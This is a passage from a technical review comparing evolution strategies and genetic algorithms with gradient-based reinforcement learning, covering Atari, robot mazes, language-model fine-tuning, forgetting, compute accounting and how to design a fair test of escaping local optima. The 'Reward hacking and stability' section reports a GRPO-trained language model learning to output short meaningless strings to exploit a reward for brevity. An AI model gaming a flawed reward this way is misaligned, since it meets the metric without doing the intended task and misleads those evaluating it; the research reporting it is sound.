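An agent trained with exploration bonuses may find a promising state but fail to get back to it, because it keeps exploring on the way. Go-Explore (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020, *First return, then explore*) is designed to avoid this by storing the states the agent has visited, returning to one of them, and exploring only from there. In the main Atari version, it returns by restoring a saved simulator state and then takes random actions. Afterwards, a learning algorithm uses the best action sequences as demonstrations to train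 a network that can cope with chance events.

This method scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, nearly four times the previous best under the same test conditions. It also scored −3,660 on Skiing and 2,281 on Venture, beating even the GA's six-billion-frame scores on two of the three games that the GA had won. Restoring the simulator isn't essential, because a policy trained with PPO can return to the stored states instead. With the agent's room and position as extra information, this version scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge.

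Ecoffet and colleagues also compared Go-Explore directly with a method that gave a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got no reward until it succeeded. Go-Explore found solutions quickly. The bonus method grouped states in the same way but found none in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. So gradient methods can explore well enough to solve such tasks, but adding a bonus may not be enough.

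### Quality diversity against reinforcement learning

The broadest comparison is in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022), which tested four quality-diversity methods against four reinforcement learning methods that have their own way of seeking diversity. The reinforcement learning methods train one network to carry out many numbered skills, with extra reward for making the skills easy to tell apart. Every method had two hours on the same type of graphics card for each task, with five runs.

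Neither group was consistently better at finding a single high-scoring policy. Here are the best median scores on the three tasks with traps:

| Task | Best quality-diversity method | Best reinforcement learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Maze | −23 | −40 |
| Ant-Maze | −9,270 | −7,620 |
| Ant-Trap | 977 | 1,280 |

Quality-diversity methods found a wider range of good behaviours on six of the seven tasks. This measure favours MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites because both used the behaviour descriptions that Chalumeau and colleagues used for scoring. MAP-Elites was less sensitive to its settings than the one reinforcement learning method whose settings they varied in the same way. The results don't support the idea that only evolutionary methods can deal with misleading rewards.

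### Choosing the behaviour description

Novelty search works only if the behaviour description captures differences that matter for the task. Coiffard and colleagues tested three descriptions with MAP-Elites on their smaller maze. MAP-Elites reached the goal within 200,000 episodes when the description was the robot's final position, and in about 900,000 when it was the average readings from three laser range finders. It failed when the description was the proportion of time that the robot's two bumpers were touching something, which can vary without the robot getting any closer to a way out.

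The final position describes behaviour very well in a maze, because the task is to reach a place. It also gives the search information about which differences in behaviour matter, which the reward-seeking GA never receives. It is less suitable in Ant-Trap, where a robot can finish in a new place without running fast. QD-PG with only diversity steps scored lower there than ordinary TD3.

More detailed descriptions also greatly increase the number of possible behaviours. If each measurement has ten possible values, two measurements give 100 behaviours, but ten give ten billion, and most of the new ones may be useless. Ma and colleagues object that novelty search essentially sweeps the whole space of policies instead of concentrating on promising regions. On Atari, Conti and colleagues described behaviour by the game's 128 bytes of memory at every time step. The policies saw only the screen,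 but the search had information that most other methods don't use. Longer episodes also tended to count as more novel, which helps in games where survival brings points.

A program can learn the description instead. AURORA, which Coiffard and colleagues tested, trains a network to compress the robot's sensor readings over an episode into a few numbers, and uses those numbers as the description. It solved the smaller maze in every typical run, but needed about 1.5 times as many episodes as MAP-Elites with the final position as the description. On the four-legged robot's maze, a version of AURORA with gradient steps reached −4.52, close to the −3.83 of PGA-MAP-Elites. Coiffard and colleagues then trained the compression network to give similar descriptions to policies with similar scores, and periodically deleted 95% of the stored policies at random, always keeping the best. These two changes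 raised the median to −3.16, although results still varied widely from run to run.

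## Fine-tuning language models without backpropagation

Language models are the largest networks on which researchers have compared ES with policy gradient methods. The largest in these comparisons has 32 billion weights, compared with four million in the Atari networks of Such and colleagues. A language model is a policy that observes the text so far and chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, as its action. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and developers then fine-tune it to earn a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

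The usual policy gradient method here is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then uses backpropagation to make the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely, limiting the size of each change much as PPO does.

Evolution strategies (ES) scores each noisy copy of the whole model on a batch of questions. Like gradient methods, it follows an estimated slope, so better results from ES could show at most that smoothing the objective helps.

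### Scores against PPO and GRPO

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven models on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. They used the same settings for every model, with only 30 perturbed copies per update, σ = 0.001, and no Adam or momentum. Each copy always chose its most likely next token, so differences in score came only from the weights. They searched for good PPO and GRPO settings separately for each model.

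The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The two GRPO columns are different implementations, and the first shows the better result from two group sizes. Dr.GRPO is a variant that drops GRPO's adjustment for answer length.

| Model (billions of weights) | Untuned | PPO | GRPO, first | GRPO, second | Dr.GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
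| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest on all seven models, but GRPO's scores depended heavily on the implementation. On the smallest model, one GRPO implementation solved 0.5% of the puzzles and the other solved 13.0%, almost as many as ES. Someone who saw only the 0.5% score might conclude that GRPO was stuck at a local optimum that ES had escaped.

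A third implementation of GRPO did better still. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with ES on two small models, using Countdown and three sets of maths problems. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points. On Countdown with the smallest Llama model, ES scored 15.2%, close to Qiu and colleagues' 16.8%, but GRPO scored 37.6%. At least for this model, ES's earlier lead seems to have come from a weak GRPO baseline.

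*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports better results for ES. After 300 updates to a model with four billion weights, ES beat GRPO on all four tasks tested, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, three ES models from Qiu and colleagues scored 76.6% to 80.6%, while three published models trained with policy gradients scored 78.0% to 80.6%. The two approaches are therefore roughly equal in accuracy, and which one scores higher depends on the set-up.

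### Reward hacking and stability

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for short answers, but not directly for correct ones. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. It never did this when trained with ES, even without the penalty.

They suggest that most models close to one that exploits the reward in this way perform poorly, so its noisy copies score badly on average. ES would then miss it for the same reason it misses any narrow peak. That is useful when the peak comes from a flaw in the reward, but it is the opposite of escaping a poor solution to find one with a higher reward.

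ES also gave more consistent results across four runs. Qiu and colleagues report that the standard deviation of GRPO's reward was 15.5 times that of ES, but they compare the least consistent GRPO setting with the most consistent ES setting. For the settings with the highest average reward (0.911 for GRPO and 0.919 for ES), GRPO's standard deviation was about five times as large.

They propose that ES does well because the reward is jagged as a function of the weights and noise in the weights smooths it, though they acknowledge that direct evidence is still missing. Dailey and colleagues measured the reward at several distances along each of 300 random directions, corresponding to values of σ from 0.0001 to 0.002. Directions that did relatively well at a small distance also tended to do relatively well at a large one, even where every perturbed copy was worse than the original. At σ = 0.001,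 ES was therefore following a slope that was already visible at smaller distances, and any ripples it smoothed away would have to be finer than those distances.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

With 30 copies and seven billion weights, the ES estimate can have a correlation of only about 0.00007 with the true gradient. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that ordinary ES is ineffective and unstable for language models because random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular to one another. It therefore restricts the search to a few directions already known to be useful. But ordinary ES does work in the experiments above.

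The analysis by Dailey and colleagues helps explain this. ES rescales the rewards of its N copies to a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies the reward-weighted average of their noise by a learning rate α. If the reward is linear and free of noise, an update moves the weights by α along the slope on average, and at random by about α/√N in each of the other directions. Together, these random movements are about 15,000 times as long as the movement along the slope.

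But random movement does harm only where the reward curves downwards. Write g for the steepness of the slope and C for the sum of the downward curvatures in all directions. An average update then gains about αg and loses about α²C/(2N), so it improves the model if

N > αC/(2g).

The number of weights doesn't appear in this condition. A billion extra weights that hardly affect the reward add almost nothing to C, so they don't require a larger population.

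In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that a small number of sharply curved directions account for most of the improvement from fine-tuning, and that this number doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the model. If so, many different perturbations help because they share a component along those directions. On three sets of questions, populations of a fixed small size still found perturbations that raised the reward as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

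Liang and colleagues' other evidence comes from long training runs. With both ES and GRPO, the reward on the training questions rose quickly, peaked and then fell, although the settings stayed the same. They argue that the sharply curved directions improve within a few updates, while noise builds up slowly in the many nearly flat ones and eventually lowers the reward more than further improvement raises it. A simple model with 16 sharp and 112 flatter directions produces the same pattern, and a larger population reduces the late decline. If this is right, a run can stop improving because of accumulated noise, with no local optimum nearby. But they inferred the curvatures from how training behaved rather than measuring them.

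Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that larger models needed smaller populations. After 300 updates, the gap in reward between runs with populations of 16 and 64 copies was 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.005 for one with 1.5 billion and 0.003 for one with 3 billion. Part of this trend may reflect how much each model had left to learn, since the largest already had a reward of about 0.9 out of 1.

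Ba and colleagues also say that ES can get trapped around a local optimum if σ is too small. The slow learning that Dailey and colleagues saw at small σ was instead due to measurement noise. Testing each copy on more questions would reduce that noise but would not help a run escape a local optimum.

### Good solutions close to the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often a single random change improves a pretrained model. They define the solution density as

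δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score on a task and m is the required improvement. With σ = 0.001, the density rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, including for an improvement of five percentage points. On some tasks, more than half of all perturbations raised the score.

Where good solutions are this common, random guessing can replace training. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes thousands of perturbed copies of the model, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by voting. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES.

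That comparison favours RandOpt when the other methods give only one answer per question. PPO, GRPO and ES all reached about 79% on Countdown with a seven-billion-weight model when their answers were chosen by a vote over 50 attempts. RandOpt's best single copy did much worse than the combined vote of its 50 copies, so its success doesn't mean that one random step reaches a network as good as a fully tuned one.

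Some of the improvement was superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RandOpt raised the accuracy of a model with three billion weights to 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's improvement also came from fixing the format.

Without pretraining, RandOpt scored close to zero at every model size. Among pretrained models, it did not improve one with 0.1 billion weights, slightly improved one with 0.5 billion, and became much more effective at about 1.5 billion. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect of pretraining in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Random changes produced useful variations after the network had trained on many kinds of curve. They had almost no effect on an untrained network and could not improve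 one that had trained only on the kind of curve used in the test.

Gan and Isola describe small pretrained models as sitting on local maxima, and large ones as sitting in a valley surrounded by higher peaks. On this description, a large model can improve in many directions when fine-tuning starts. Pretraining lowers the average error over many kinds of text, so the resulting model need not be at an optimum for any one task. A method that starts from that model may not have to escape a local optimum.

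The evidence for the first description is weaker. It comes from 1,000 random perturbations per model, and perturbations of this size can all be harmful even on an ordinary slope. On Countdown, one of the tasks used, both ES and the second version of GRPO raised the smallest Qwen2.5 model from almost zero to at least 13%. The starting weights were therefore probably not at a local maximum, even though random guessing rarely found anything better.

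### Different weights with no valley between them

Hoy and colleagues compared the weights that ES and GRPO reach. They trained a model on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates per task, and measured how far the weights moved from their pretrained values.

| After task | ES | GRPO | Random-walk formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.28 | 1.00 | 87 |
| 2 | 122.76 | 1.15 | 122 |
| 3 | 149.99 | 1.65 | 150 |
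| 4 | 173.00 | 1.84 | 173 |

The last column uses their formula for ES in directions that don't affect the reward. After T updates of a model with d weights, the expected squared distance is

α²dT/N.

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this random walk accounts for almost all of the distance. The useful part is tiny by comparison, because ES rescales the rewards, which limits its average movement along any direction fixed in advance to α per update, or 0.075 over 100 updates.

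So ES ends up far from GRPO mainly because it drifts, and distance alone doesn't show that it escaped a local optimum. Hoy and colleagues also measured accuracy at three points along the straight line between the two final models. Accuracy changed smoothly, and some of the points in between matched or beat both models. They conclude that the two solutions lie in the same basin.

Three points could miss a narrow dip. GRPO had also barely moved from the pretrained weights, so the line mostly retraces the path from those weights to the ES solution. Even so, the measurement could have revealed a valley, and none appeared. Rahn and colleagues, by contrast, usually found valleys between TD3 policies from separate runs. One likely reason for the difference is that ES and GRPO started from the same pretrained model.

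### The dispute over forgetting

This wandering might damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. With ES, accuracy on HellaSwag fell by about 10% from its best level, while with GRPO it stayed stable. ES had almost stopped improving on Countdown after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling. Abdi and colleagues attribute this to the size and spread of ES's weight changes, which after 500 updates were about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's.

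The random-walk formula fits this account, since further updates add little except noise once the model has learned the task. Hoy and colleagues likewise found that 300 ES updates per task gave the best score on a single task but badly damaged earlier skills when the tasks came one after another. With 100 updates per task, the model retained the earlier tasks about as well as with GRPO, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. ES improved the score on an instruction-following test by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

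Ba and colleagues dispute that moving far from the starting weights causes forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models but largely kept their performance on other tasks. The models also kept most of what they had learned when the smallest changes were undone, which returned 78% to 93% of the changed weights to their original values. Ba and colleagues think Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to a small training set. This is plausible because both studies that found forgetting used 200 training examples per task, while Ba and colleagues used much larger sets.

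Their evidence has a gap, though, because a model that learns nothing new is likely to forget less. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ES lowered accuracy on the training task, GSM8K, from 91.8% to 91.0%.

### Solving more problems with repeated attempts

A model with higher accuracy on a single attempt can still be able to solve fewer problems when given more attempts. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 50% and the second solves 40% on average. With eight attempts, the first still solves 50%, while the second solves about 98%.

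Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found a milder version of this contrast between GRPO and ES. They trained six models on GSM8K, and ES usually overtook the policy gradient method once models had more than two attempts per problem. With enough attempts, the untrained Qwen2.5 models also overtook their policy-gradient versions, but they never overtook the ES versions. ES kept its advantage over published policy-gradient models with up to 32 billion weights. Ba and colleagues report the same pattern, with the GRPO-trained model solving fewer problems than the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

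This narrowing resembles the risky-path example, in which an agent stops trying an option before it has learned to use it. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 92% of the time. Their rewards are then equal, so the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO. If training on other questions lowers the chance further, the training itself can move the model onto a plateau.

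ES seems to avoid much of this narrowing, but that doesn't show it can escape a plateau once stuck, because the original model could already solve many of these problems occasionally. Gradient methods also have remedies. Hayes and colleagues mention allowing larger policy changes at each update and rewarding a varied set of answers, although rewarding variety can reduce accuracy on the first attempt.

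Weight noise can also help a method that uses backpropagation. Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, trained models without giving them the correct answers, treating the majority answer as correct. Their method, ESRL, collects answers from perturbed copies and then updates the central model by gradient. A model with eight billion weights averaged 55.1% across nine benchmarks before training, 52.9% after ordinary ES and 62.4% after ESRL. A gradient method that drew all its answers from one model reached 60.2%. The perturbations helped collect experience for the gradient updates, as parameter noise did in Plappert and colleagues' work on Atari.

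### Switching methods partway

An escape from a local optimum would be easiest to see if ES took over from a gradient method that had stalled. Ba and colleagues ran the closest experiment, dividing a fixed number of updates equally between the two methods and trying both orders. The table shows average accuracy on the first attempt. The first three models were trained on GSM8K and tested on six different tests, and the last was trained on harder maths problems and tested on four maths tests.

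| Model (billions of weights) | GRPO | ES | ES, then GRPO | GRPO, then ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 42.9 | 41.5 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 47.1 | 45.9 | 46.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 61.0 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5) | 52.9 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 51.6 |

GRPO alone scored highest every time. Switching from GRPO to ES halfway didn't raise the score above that of GRPO alone, as it should have if GRPO had been at a local optimum that ES could escape. Starting with ES didn't lead GRPO to a better region either. The mixed runs sometimes solved more problems when given repeated attempts. On the hard maths tests, ES followed by GRPO solved 79.2% within 32 attempts, compared with 78.0% for GRPO and 78.9% for ES.

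However, Ba and colleagues switched at a fixed time and did not check whether GRPO had stopped improving. A direct test would start from a GRPO run whose reward had levelled off and stayed flat even with many more answers per question. One copy of that model would continue with ES and another with GRPO, using the same amount of computation. A third copy would restart GRPO with more varied sampling, since a model that has merely stopped trying some answers may not need ES to recover.

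## How much computation a fair test needs

A method that stays at a local optimum for a billion frames might leave it after ten billion. So any claim that one method escapes and another doesn't needs to specify a training budget and its unit. Researchers count frames, episodes, passes through the network or hours, and which method wins can depend on the unit.

### What the Atari runs cost

Such and colleagues gave these approximate costs per game:

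| | DQN | A3C | ES | GA | GA, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 6 billion |
| Time | 7–10 days | 4 days | 1 hour | 1 or 4 hours | 6 or 24 hours |
| Forward passes | 450 million | 250 million | 250 million | 250 million | 1.5 billion |
| Backward passes | 400 million | 250 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total operations | 1.25 billion | 1 billion | 250 million | 250 million | 1.5 billion |

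The shorter GA times are for 720 processor cores on many machines, and the longer ones are for a single desktop with 48 cores and four graphics cards.

In a forward pass, the network turns its input into an output, and a backward pass is the backpropagation that follows. The agents choose an action only on every fourth frame, so a billion frames takes 250 million forward passes. Counting only those frames would make the same run appear to use a quarter as much computation. DQN makes 50 million decisions in its 200 million frames, but it learns from each stored step about eight times. DQN's total counts a backward pass as two forward passes, and by that rule A3C's total should be 750 million, not a billion.

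In the game Kangaroo, whether the GA beats DQN depends on whether they are compared by operations or by frames. The GA scored 3,790 after a billion frames and 11,254 after six billion, while DQN scored 7,259. The GA used a fifth as many operations as DQN in the shorter run and 20% more in the longer one, so the longer run is the closer match in operations, and the GA wins. Measured in frames, the GA had five times as much experience as DQN even in the shorter run, which it lost. DQN would be the better choice on a real robot, where experience is slow and expensive to collect.

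The longer runs improved all 13 of the GA's scores, and on most games its scores still hadn't levelled off. The GA now beat DQN and A3C on seven games each and ES on eight, up from six against each. But the other three methods weren't also run for six times as long, and more time can help them too. Salimans and colleagues list a score of 6,723 for A3C on Asterix after one day of training, while A3C's four-day score in the GA comparison is 22,140.

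The operation counts leave out some of the computation. ES averages thousands of noise vectors in every update, and its networks need extra forward passes to normalise their internal signals. Such and colleagues say the GA ran slightly faster than ES for these two reasons, although Salimans and colleagues call the computation added by normalisation negligible. The GA has overhead too, because about 300 of the 1,300 episodes in each generation serve only to pick the elite.

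### Episodes, steps and generations

Computation on the humanoid task is harder to compare because it is reported in different units. The policies that Lehman and colleagues compared took a million episodes of training with ES, 62.5 million episodes with the GA and about 21.5 million simulation steps with TRPO.

An episode of this task lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends as soon as the robot falls over, which an untrained robot does almost immediately. ES needed the same amount of simulation as TRPO if its episodes lasted 21.5 steps on average, and nearly 47 times as much if every episode ran to the limit. TRPO probably needed less, because a robot learning to walk soon stays up for more than 21 steps, but the size of the difference is unclear.

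Generations are an even worse unit because their size differs between algorithms. The GA needed about 15 times as many generations as ES to reach 6,000 points, but about 94 times as many episodes. Each GA generation ran 12,501 networks for five episodes each, while an ES generation had 10,000 episodes in total.

The result can also depend on when the comparison stops. Salimans and colleagues trained TRPO for five million steps and recorded how many steps ES needed to make the same progress. The table gives ES's steps as a multiple of TRPO's, so ES needed fewer steps wherever the number is below 1.

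| Task | 25% of TRPO's progress | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.05 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 8.02 | 7.88 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, ES was about twice as fast at first but seven or eight times slower by the end, so a researcher who stopped early would have picked the wrong method for a long run.

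### The price of estimating a slope

ES needs many episodes because each one gives little information about the gradient. The theory of how many it needs mostly concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no local minima other than the global one.

Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, points out that computing the whole gradient of a function takes at most about four times as much work as computing the function once, however many variables it has. This applies to any function that a program computes in differentiable steps. Evaluating the function twice gives the slope along only one direction.

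Nesterov's method chooses a random direction u, with independent standard normal entries, measures the slope s along it, and moves by −hsu, where h is the step size. On average, su equals the gradient g. But nearly all of u is at right angles to g, and with n variables the average squared length of su can be n + 4 times that of g. If the function's curvature is at most L in every direction, the average change in the function per step is at most

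−h|g|² + ½Lh²(n + 4)|g|².

For random directions, the best step size is h = 1/(L(n + 4)), which lowers the function by |g|²/(2L(n + 4)). With the exact gradient, the same calculation gives |g|²/(2L), so random directions need about n times as many steps. A gradient step takes about twice as much computation as a random-direction step, so with four million weights, random directions need about two million times as much computation in total.

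Noise can increase the computation needed further. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) considered functions that are averages over random events, so each evaluation gives only a sample. To get within ε of the best value, a gradient method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². A method that compares pairs of function values needs a number proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of variables, and they proved that no such method can do better in general. With only one function value per random event, the number of steps grows at least as fast as d²/ε².

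Comparing values in pairs works better because both values come from the same random event. In a game, this would mean giving two copies of a policy the same random seed, so that neither looks better just by luck.

A larger population reduces the number of steps needed to train many weights, but not the total computation. If a method with d weights averages m directions per step, the number of steps is proportional to 1 + d/m, and the number of function evaluations to m + d. With four million weights, averaging 10,000 directions per step instead of one cuts the number of steps by a factor of nearly 10,000 and hardly changes the total work.

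These results show how much computation a method needs to follow a smooth slope, but not how much it needs to escape a local optimum. A method could be millions of times slower on a smooth slope and still be the only one that escapes a local optimum.

### Weights that hardly matter

Salimans and colleagues argue that what counts is the effective dimension of the problem, which can be far smaller than the number of weights. Suppose a model predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of features, and someone feeds it every feature twice. It now has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder. ES makes the same progress as before if its learning rate is halved and σ is smaller. (They say that σ should be halved as well. But the noise in the two copies of each weight partly cancels, so the right factor is 1/√2, or about 0.71.)

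Nesterov's calculation leads to the same conclusion. The factor n + 4 allows for a function that curves sharply in every direction. If the function changes along only k directions, the factor falls to k + 4. Training a network with four million weights but an effective dimension of 1,000 would take about 1,000 times as many steps as with exact gradients, rather than four million times as many.

On Atari, Salimans and colleagues got slightly better results on average with the larger of two networks, which fits this argument. However, they attribute the improvement to large networks having fewer local minima.

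The best evidence for a low effective dimension comes from language models. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning a small number of new variables, which together control all the weights, can work as well as fine-tuning every weight. Gan and Isola mention a 2026 result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks with only 13 parameters changed. But pretraining may cause the low dimension, so these findings may not apply to an Atari network that starts from random weights.

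### More machines and larger populations

ES can finish sooner than a gradient method even when it needs more computation, because its work is easy to divide among many machines. In the version by Salimans and colleagues, every worker has the random seeds of all the others. After an episode, a worker sends one number, the return. Each worker then regenerates everyone's noise from the seeds and calculates the same update. For a network with four million weights, a gradient takes about 16 megabytes and a return only four bytes. The GA can likewise send a network as a list of seeds, and Such and colleagues found this list to be 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller than the network.

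On the humanoid, ES took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, or about 198 and 240 core-hours. The extra cores saved time but not computation. On the single machine, ES was about as fast as existing reinforcement learning methods, so a comparison in hours partly measures how many processors each team had. Gradient methods can also use parallel simulation, as the PPO runs with thousands of simultaneous environments did.

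Ordinary ES is inefficient on graphics cards, which work fastest when many inputs share the same weights. In ES every copy of the network has its own. Sarkar and colleagues solved this problem with EGGROLL, a version of ES that uses simpler noise. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ordinary ES draws about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and r columns, and uses

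E = ABᵀ/√r

as the noise. With r = 1, this takes only 8,192 random numbers. If W is the layer's weight matrix and x its input, the output is

x(W + σE)ᵀ = xWᵀ + (σ/√r)(xB)Aᵀ.

The first term uses the same matrix for every copy, so the graphics card can calculate it for the whole population together. The second term adds little computation. The update can still be any matrix, because it sums the noise from many copies.

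EGGROLL's simpler noise made training about 100 times faster for models with billions of weights when using large populations, and it reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it. The simpler noise didn't seem to hurt performance. On 16 reinforcement learning tasks, EGGROLL matched ordinary ES on seven, beat it on seven and lost on two.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per update on a single graphics card. (They compare this with a population of 1,440 for Salimans and colleagues, but that was the number of processor cores. ES used 10,000 episodes per update on the humanoid.) With the same amount of text per update, the largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation, but it took about 180 times as many hours on graphics cards. ES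 therefore has the advantage only when text is scarcer than computation. The two models had different designs, and the backpropagation run used plain SGD, so the training method may not explain the whole difference in error.

A huge population would help a search cross valleys sooner, but not with fewer episodes. With a million offspring instead of 1,000, the Atari GA would cross a gap 5σ wide about once every three or four generations instead of every 3,500, but each crossing would still take 3.5 million episodes on average. A 6σ gap would take around 1,000 generations even with a million offspring. Similarly, ES with 100 times as many copies can detect a better region at a given distance in a hundredth of the updates, but it needs the same number of episodes.

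EGGROLL's noise may reach further along some directions. With r = 1, the noise in each weight is the product of two random numbers. If both are normal, their product exceeds 5σ about once in 1,000 copies, compared with once in 3.5 million for normal noise. Most directions combine many weights, though, and along those the noise is close to normal.

### Designing a decisive test

Five runs per method, as in the Atari comparison, are too few to show that one method escapes more often than another. Suppose one method escapes in four runs out of five and the other in one. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test). With ten runs per method and the same escape rates, eight out of ten and two out of ten, that falls to about 2%.

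Even ten runs per method may miss a large difference. If one method's true escape rate is 80% and the other's is 20%, the chance of finding a significant difference (p < 0.05) is 38% with five runs per method, 64% with ten and about 96% with 20. Testing many games increases the risk of false positives. With 13 games and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 49%.

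The test should start from policies that have already stalled. A team could train a gradient method 20 times on a maze with a known trap, and again on Frostbite, where the GA made most of its progress after the first generation. The team would then use larger batches and very small weight changes to check which of the stalled policies are at local optima. It would continue training each of those policies separately with the GA, ES and the original gradient method, all maximising the same return. The GA's first population should contain only mutated copies of the stalled policy. If it also contained new random networks, the GA could succeed through random search alone.

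Momentum needs a separate comparison because it can carry the weights past a local optimum only if they are already moving. At a stalled policy, the sum of past gradients has decayed to almost nothing, so switching momentum on there would be a poor test. The team should instead start from a network saved well before the stall and train it with and without momentum. Momentum also lengthens the steps on a steady slope, so the version without it needs its own learning rate. The GA should start from the same saved network too.

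Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, on policies that play no part in the final comparison. Such and colleagues chose the GA's settings using six of the 13 test games, including Venture, one of the three games the GA won. Sarkar and colleagues came closer to a fair procedure by tuning each method on each task and then running the chosen settings with ten random seeds. The most important GA setting to tune is σ.

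Researchers should also restart the gradient method from new random weights, using the same total computation as the genetic algorithm (GA). A GA that does no better than these restarts has no practical advantage, even if it does jump out of local optima.

Before the test, the team should set the return that counts as an escape. During the test, it should record simulation steps, forward and backward passes, and hours on named hardware, then plot the share of runs that have escaped against each measure. The choice of unit doesn't matter if the GA leads on every plot, but if the curves cross, the answer depends on the budget. A method that never escapes in 20 runs may still be able to, since even with a true escape rate of 14%, about 5% of 20-run sets would contain no escapes.

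Fisher's test is no longer appropriate because all the methods start from the same policies. Only policies from which one method escapes and the other doesn't provide evidence of a difference between the two. If there are ten of these and the GA escapes from nine, p is about 0.02. The team could then check the GA's family trees to see whether a mutation crossed a valley.

At the 2017 speeds, 20 GA runs of a billion frames would take a little over three days on one desktop, while 20 A3C runs, one after another, would take about 80 days.
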